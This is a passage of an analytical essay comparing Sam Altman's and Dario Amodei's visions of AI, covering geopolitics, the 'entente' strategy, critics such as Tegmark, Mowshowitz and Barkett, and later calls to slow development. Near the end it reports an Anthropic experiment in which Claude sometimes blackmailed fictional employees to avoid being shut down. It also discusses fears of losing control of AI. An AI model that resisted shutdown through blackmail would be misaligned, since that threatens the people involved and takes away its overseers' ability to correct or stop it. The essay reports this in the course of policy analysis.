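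Other writers later developed a similar argument, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks it into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, it will therefore sabotage the project, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The sabotage could include strikes on data centres and their power supply. If all three claims are true, the entente can't get its decisive lead. If China acts and the United States doesn't back down, they could end up in a war neither wants.

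Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives rivals more reason to worry. He compares a fight between a country with powerful AI and one without it to "a war between humans and mice". He thinks powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and that a leading country could use its AI to build better AI and extend its lead. He offers these as reasons for democracies to stay ahead, but officials in Beijing could use every one of them to argue that China must not fall behind.

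T. Greer, who writes about China and strategy, questioned whether people would choose liberal democracy even if the entente succeeded. In Mowshowitz's summary, Greer points out that liberal democrats can't win free and fair elections in countries that hold most of the world's population. Amodei could reply that those voters lack good information or economic security, but some may understand liberal values well and still reject them, and an AI that told them the truth wouldn't change that.

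### Tegmark's suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark made a more fundamental objection in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because he thinks people will probably build AGI before they know how to control it, in which case both sides lose, whoever finishes first. He expects the result to be an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother.

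He writes that most work on alignment trains language models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He adds that the first AGI will probably combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and that research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to cite or publish an actual plan for aligning or controlling one.

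The disagreement is easier to see with some algebra. Let $q$ be the probability that whoever builds AGI first can control it. For one country, winning with control is worth $W$, a rival's winning with control costs $A$, and a loss of control costs everyone $L$. The expected values are

$$\text{win: } qW - (1-q)L \qquad \text{rival wins: } -qA - (1-q)L.$$

Winning is better than losing the race by $q(W+A)$, which is positive whenever there is any chance of control. So if somebody is bound to build AGI, and racing doesn't change $q$, Amodei is right that democracies should try to build it first. But if both countries can stop, and stopping is worth zero, winning is better than stopping only when $q > L/(W+L)$. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, $q$ has to be above 90%. Cutting corners would lower $q$, which would make racing worse.

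Tegmark therefore needs to show that both countries could stop. He proposes that each develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, at full speed and ban anything that fails national safety standards. Governments already regulate drugs and aircraft out of self-interest, and he thinks the United States and China would do the same for AI. He expects them to then harmonize their rules and press other countries to follow.

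This avoids the need for trust at the start, but the comparison with drugs is imperfect. A country that bans an unsafe drug protects its own patients even if its neighbour sells it, whereas a country that bans uncontrollable AGI is still exposed if its neighbour builds it. Self-interest may therefore not be enough unless countries can check what their neighbours are doing. Amodei wrote in 2026 that he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he saw some chance of it on biological weapons.

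Mowshowitz adds that Amodei can't really set the control problem aside while he discusses democracy, because how people keep control of powerful AI will largely determine who rules. For example, if control depends on a handful of people with special access, the world could be very undemocratic even if the AI behaves well.

### Altman's democratic coalition

Altman published his views on AI and geopolitics two months before "The Intelligence Age", which gives little sign of them. His Washington Post article of 25 July 2024, *Who will control the future of AI?*, described a choice between a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarians use it to expand their power. "There is no third option", he wrote. He also told Axios (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024) that the "small 'd' democratic" world needed to win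 and that Washington wasn't taking this seriously enough.

Fudzilla's *Democratic AI needs to be ready for Authoritarian AI* (2024) lists four proposals in Altman's article: better security, more infrastructure, commercial diplomacy and global norms. Lockwood's *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* quotes Altman's call for security measures that would ensure "our coalition maintains the lead". About three months before Amodei proposed the entente, then, Altman had called for a leading coalition that shared its benefits. Amodei was much more explicit about military superiority and about forcing rivals to give up.

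In September Altman wanted to avoid scarcity by building enough infrastructure for everyone to use AI, but in his July article he had wanted infrastructure to "equip U.S. firms with the computing power" to expand access. Infrastructure built for U.S. firms could also give everyone access, but it might not.

GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found Altman's proposals more detailed than his earlier ones, with an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but thought the article did not address the full problem.

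### A compute budget for everyone

By February 2025 Altman was more worried about the balance of power between people and their governments. In *Three Observations* he warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to control their populations through mass surveillance and loss of autonomy. His answer was to give individuals more power, even if that meant releasing more open-source models and accepting some trade-offs with safety. He also worried that capital would gain at labour's expense, and tentatively suggested a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth.

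Altman did not say how large the compute budget would be. Divided equally among eight billion people, the roughly 30 gigawatts that the world's AI data centres draw would come to less than 4 watts each, which is less than an ordinary phone charger supplies. His observations support different answers on whether equal budgets would make people equal. By his logarithmic rule, someone with a thousand times the standard budget gets only a fixed amount of extra intelligence, but if the value of intelligence grows super-exponentially, that fixed amount could be extremely valuable.

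The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* compared Altman's *Three Observations* with "Machines of Loving Grace". It contrasted Altman's reliance on individual empowerment with Amodei's interest in government action, redistribution and help for poor countries. It called Altman's dream of equality naive because political and economic institutions still block people with brilliant ideas. The comparison is often mistakenly applied to "The Intelligence Age", which the article did not discuss.

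The contrast is fair on economics but less so on politics. Amodei imagines an AI version of the activist Srđa Popović in everyone's pocket, which would be a tool for individuals, while Altman's 2024 article asks the US government to do a great deal. Neither explains how a citizen with a small share of the compute would resist a government with a large share.

### The entente in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei restated the case for democratic leadership in AI but added limits on how democracies should use it. He argues that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that check. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, by implication including his own. He thinks democracies should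 use AI for defence except where it would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and wants great caution with fully autonomous weapons. The five defences he lists against autocracy don't include sharing the benefits of AI, which was the cooperative half of his earlier entente strategy.

In May 2026 the United States, the most important member of Amodei's coalition, was making a deal with China, the rival he wanted to isolate. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, where they agreed to joint boards of trade and investment and pledged "strategic stability", according to Phenomenal World's *The Beijing Pivot* (2026). That same week, on 14 May, Anthropic published a policy paper, which Backer (2026) quotes, urging the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party while there was still time.

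American policy on chips has moved closer to Amodei's position. He called blocking sales of chips and chip-making tools to China perhaps the most important single step. Chinese companies had got around the existing controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times.

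Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. This supports Amodei's focus on chips and shows that Altman's two ingredients, energy and chips, can't simply replace each other. But it doesn't mean the US lead will last. At the same tenfold yearly fall in cost, a fourteenfold disadvantage in compute is a delay of about 14 months. This is a rough guide, since it compares only two sites and ignores everything else the two countries have.

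The entente also needs what Amodei called close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, but Anthropic's own experience of this has been poor. Amodei had recommended export controls as a way to slow down China, but on 12 June the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company couldn't restore them until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare argued that the government now had a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order that June had disclaimed one.

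Anthropic has also been in dispute with the Pentagon because it refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Those limits are close to the ones Amodei drew in January, although the surveillance limit protects only a democracy's own residents. He had wanted legislation, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to restrain governments that use AI. Without them, Anthropic, a private company, has been trying to restrain the government through the terms on which it supplies its models, though Amodei himself thinks such companies need close watching.

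## How each essay treats risk, and what critics make of both

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about ways AI could do harm, a subject that takes up very little of either 2024 essay. Altman and Amodei had both warned of extreme risks before. Altman didn't explain why he left those warnings out of his essay, while Amodei gave four reasons why he usually focuses on risks.

### What each man says about danger

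Altman writes that the Intelligence Age brings "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" and "will not be an entirely positive story". He adds that the upside is so tremendous that people owe it to themselves to find a way through the risks, but he doesn't say there what the risks are. He later says that AI, like other technologies, will have downsides, but discusses only its effect on the labour market. His only other concrete warning is that building too little infrastructure could lead to wars over scarce AI.

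Altman's most confident line, "we will solve the remaining problems", comes just after he says that many details still need to be figured out. He seems to mean the problems of making AI more capable, so it would be unfair to read the line as a promise about safety, but he doesn't make that promise elsewhere in the essay either. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that he didn't try to answer the many experts who fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators. He knew the argument, since in January 2023 he had described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported in Fortune.

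In *Can AI Really Save the Future?*, the lawyer Ralph Losey agreed with Altman about jobs but thought he had picked an easy example that let him avoid harder ones. Losey wanted Altman to discuss biased training data, deepfakes in court and military reliance on AI, but suspected that these would have spoiled the tone of a deliberately "feel good" article.

Amodei begins with the risks. He says people wrongly take him for a "doomer", and that he concentrates on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a good future. He argues that market forces will deliver the technology and many of its benefits anyway, whereas people can greatly change how likely the risks are. He also worries that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI, and he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. His last reason for focusing on risks is that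 talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take the subject less seriously.

Amodei then sets the risks aside and describes a world in which "everything goes right". He mentions alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers and users intend, only once, in passing. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks".

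Amodei expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits with almost no help, and he wants people to work on the risks. Altman wants people to work on the benefits by building more chips and power plants, and he doesn't say what in particular they should do about the risks. If Amodei is right about markets, investors would pay for much of what Altman asks for anyway. Amodei makes exceptions for poor countries and democracy, where he thinks good results will take deliberate effort.

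### The assumed can opener

Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, both objected to Amodei's assumption that AI will be aligned. Mowshowitz compared it to an old joke in which an economist, stranded on an island with tinned food and no tools, begins by assuming a can opener. He liked the essay and thought it worthwhile to ask how good things could get, but he feared that readers would mistake it for a baseline forecast. He thinks that by default nobody will solve alignment or control.

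He also thought Amodei had combined incompatible solutions. Amodei never says how people keep control of powerful AI, and the method seems to change between sections. In his discussion of limiting factors, AI avoids harming people because of its own preferences. Under the entente strategy, it gives a coalition of democracies military superiority, so it must be willing to do harm for some governments. A dissident's AI obeys its user against the state. In one of the economies Amodei imagines, AI systems decide what to reward people for. One kind of AI might do all of this, but somebody would have to decide whose wishes take priority when they conflict.

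Some algebra shows where this objection matters most. Let $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ be the different ways people might keep AI under control, and let $G$ be a good outcome in some field. If we assume that one of these methods works, the chance of a good outcome is

$$P(G) = \sum_i P(M_i)\,P(G \mid M_i).$$

In medicine, $P(G \mid M_i)$ is probably similar for every method, because nearly anyone who controlled powerful AI would want it to cure cancer. In politics, it could range from high to almost zero, because the method of control largely determines who rules. The objection therefore weakens Amodei's forecasts for biology only slightly, but it greatly weakens his hopes for democracy.

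Amodei can fairly reply that he stated his condition openly. He writes near the end that he doesn't know whether his world is realistic, and that everyone, including AI companies, will have to help prevent the risks. One LessWrong reader extended this defence, arguing that even the essay's moderate pace of change follows from alignment, because competition would push companies to deploy AI faster than society could cope with, but an aligned AI would care about this and refuse. Mowshowitz thought this position was possible but probably not Amodei's, and said Amodei should be much more explicit if it was.

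The pace of progress in "Machines of Loving Grace" can be read as a forecast or as a hope. Amodei mostly derives it from the time experiments take, which makes it a forecast. But he adds in a footnote that "tame is good from a societal perspective" and that his pace is probably near the limit of what society can absorb, which makes it sound like a hope. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasts, read the essay as a lower bound on what AI could do if the biggest risks went away. On that reading, Amodei's scenario assumes slower progress, as well as less danger, than AI could bring.

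Another LessWrong reader complained about Anthropic's publications as a whole, having found the word "extinction" nowhere on the company's website or Amodei's. Anthropic wrote instead of "catastrophic" risks, a term that can cover damage of $100 million or more. OpenAI, by contrast, mentioned human extinction in the second paragraph of its page on Superalignment, its project for controlling superintelligence, and Altman had written two posts on existential threats from AI about a decade earlier. Meanwhile, Amodei had explained the benefits of AI to a broad audience at great length.

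The complaint was reasonable, but two exceptions came up in the discussion. Amodei had called existential risk a serious possibility in written testimony to Congress, and both he and Altman had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI had used plainer language elsewhere, but Altman used none of it in "The Intelligence Age."

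### Scientist, salesman and fundraiser

Losey reviewed both essays within weeks and drew the sharpest personal contrast between the two men. In *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI*, he wrote that Amodei is "not a salesman like Sam Altman" but an experienced scientist, with a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and postdoctoral work at Stanford's medical school. Those credentials are a good reason to take Amodei seriously on cells and neurons, but a much weaker reason to trust his views on China or economic growth, and he describes himself as only an informed amateur in economic development. Despite the "salesman" remark, Losey admires Altman and thinks his predictions have some basis in science.

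In September 2025, Axios' *Shield your eyes* gave Altman's essay 5 out of 5 on a "utopia meter" and Amodei's 3. It compared Altman's tone to that of "the nerd next door" and Amodei's to that of a middle-aged professor talking after a drink. The article didn't explain the scale, which seems to measure tone more than content. Amodei's prediction that people could live to 150 is at least as utopian as Altman's virtual tutors, and he gives it a much tighter deadline. He probably scored lower because he hedges and names obstacles.

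Other journalists saw both men as salesmen. In The Verge's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024), Kylie Robison noted that Altman's essay came just before a $6.6 billion funding round and that Anthropic was reportedly hoping to raise money at a $40 billion valuation when Amodei published his. She called Amodei's essay "a pitch for investors" and thought growing competition had forced even a cautious company to make grand promises. Quartz also connected the essays to fundraising.

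The timing is only weak evidence of a motive, because AI companies raise money so often. If a company is raising money, or about to, half the time, then an essay's appearing near a funding round can at most double the odds that it is a pitch. Robison also made Amodei sound more extravagant than he was. She listed mind uploading among his promises, though he wrote that it would likely fall outside his window of 5 to 10 years. She also quoted him as saying that AI might "structurally favor democracy" without mentioning his condition that democracies must first control the most powerful AI.

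Losey rejected the view of "cynics" that "Machines of Loving Grace" was only a sales pitch, though he granted that money, fame and power also motivate people. He cited Amodei's statement that people need an inspiring vision as well as a plan to fight fires, but a sales pitch could include the same statement. Passages that would not help a sales pitch are better evidence, such as Amodei's view that the present economic system will eventually stop making sense.

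### Barkett's four shared moves

Emilio Barkett (2026) of Columbia University thinks the fundraising explanation is incomplete. His paper, *The Compulsory Imaginary*, is a close reading of just these two essays. He borrows the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary" from the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who use the term for a shared vision of a desirable future, reached through science and technology, that institutions publicly promote. Jasanoff and Kim mainly studied governments, such as South Korea's when it promoted nuclear energy. Barkett argues that AI companies now promote such visions too, without having to answer to voters. In his view, an essay like Altman's serves a company's existing interests and also helps establish the company as a rightful steward of humanity's future.

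He finds four rhetorical moves in both essays:

| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption: disclaiming the role of prophet, then playing it | Concedes that the story won't be entirely positive, then returns to the tremendous upside | Criticizes leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the defeat of most diseases |
| Teleological naturalization: making AI look like history's next step | Runs from the Stone Age to the Industrial Age and along "the path to the Intelligence Age" | Says AI will speed humanity towards where it "was already headed" |
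| Qualified acknowledgment: admitting a problem, then absorbing it into the optimism | Answers worries about jobs with the lamplighter | Lists limiting factors, then makes his forecasts look like the result of careful reasoning |
| Implicit indispensability: making the company necessary without presenting it as a business | Uses a "we" that can mean humanity or OpenAI | Keeps Anthropic in the background of a future that needs what it builds |

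Barkett concludes that the two rivals' essays share one structure despite their different styles and attitudes to risk. Since competitors have reasons to sound different, he thinks the similarity comes at least partly from their companies' position.

Some of Barkett's observations are very good. Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" does present decades of rival theories and expensive bets as something that simply happened. Both essays treat people in poor countries as beneficiaries and never as people with a say in what companies build. Barkett wants public forums where AI companies must present their interests as interests, and one could support that without accepting his theory.

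Barkett's evidence doesn't establish his theory. He has no control case, so he can't show that running a leading AI company makes people write this way. An optimistic professor with nothing to sell might make the same four moves. He writes that the absence of a comparable negative case is "itself informative", but without that comparison we can't know what it would have found. A better test would be to give readers many essays about AI with the authors' names removed, ask them to mark the four moves, and see whether the heads of AI companies make them more often than others do. The Axios guide includes two candidates, by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen called preventable deaths caused by slowing AI "a form of murder", which is not a qualified acknowledgment of risk.

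Barkett's two cases aren't independent either, because Amodei had worked at OpenAI and published within weeks of Altman. Barkett accepts that imitation might explain part of the similarity. He also acknowledges having no data on readers, so he can't say whether the moves persuade anyone.

Barkett sometimes makes Amodei sound more confident than he is. He treats "eternal 1991" as a forecast that democracy will triumph permanently, but Amodei presents it as an optimistic possibility that may well not happen. Barkett also attributes to Amodei a range of "10x to 1000x" for scientific progress. Amodei suggests a tenfold speed-up and is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be 100 to 200 times the normal rate. Barkett has apparently turned a thousand years into a thousandfold, and he puts "maybe 1000x" in quotation marks although Amodei didn't write it.

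These mistakes matter because Barkett's argument depends on showing that Amodei's hedges don't narrow the claims that follow them, as he says real hedges would. At least one does, because after warning against science fiction, Amodei leaves mind uploading out of his predictions, whereas Altman promises a space colony. The label "qualified acknowledgment" also hides the main difference in how the two men treat risk. Altman says there are risks but the upside is tremendous, while Amodei says the upside will come only if people deal with the risks, which they may fail to do.

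### From warnings to a slower pace

Altman gave alignment more attention in *The Gentle Singularity*, his June 2025 post. He proposed first solving alignment, so that AI reliably acts on what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He cited social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, since they are very good at keeping people scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long run. He didn't say what should happen if superintelligence arrives before alignment is solved.

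Most of the post was as hopeful as before. According to *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, Altman imagined people solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonize space the next. Mowshowitz had complained in October 2024 that Altman talks about a world with AGI as if it were essentially today's world with some cool new things. The new post was open to the same objection. In the autumn after the post, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

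Amodei published his companion essay on risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. In it, he called the coming years "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He discusses five kinds of danger: AI that acts against human wishes, people who use AI for mass destruction, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change.

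In his argument about mass destruction, Amodei treats the virtual biologist of his first essay as a threat. Few people today have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one person in a million had the wish, one in 100,000 had the skill, and the two were unrelated, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 with the wish but, on average, only 0.08 with both. An AI that gave everyone the skill would make all 8,000 dangerous. Amodei thinks the overlap today is even smaller than chance would predict, because people with the discipline to become experts rarely want to kill at random.

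Amodei rejects the theory that training inevitably makes AI seek power, but he thinks models are unpredictable enough to act against human wishes in dangerous ways. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were going to shut it down. Amodei's remedies include training models to have a good character, looking inside them for hidden motives, and passing laws that make companies disclose what they find. This partly answers the can-opener objection, because he now says what he hopes will keep AI under control, but he hasn't shown that it will be enough. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei's essay was good in many respects and "a mild positive update on Anthropic".

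In that essay, Amodei still thought that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because other companies would continue, and so would autocracies even if all the democracies stopped. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to the December 2026 Axios article "AI leaders beg".

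Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that November. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If a new generation of models took six months to build, the wait would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half, slowing the loop in which AI builds better AI.

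David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. His charge resembles the suspicion that Amodei's optimistic essay drew, and is just as hard to settle from the text alone. The rules might burden Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic, but they would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs.

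Altman and Amodei therefore differ much less on risk than they did. Both now want to solve alignment before superintelligence spreads, and both have supported a slower pace. Amodei still goes into far more detail about what could go wrong and what governments should do about it. Altman's support for the September call doesn't commit him to the November plan, and the power to block training would apply to OpenAI too.
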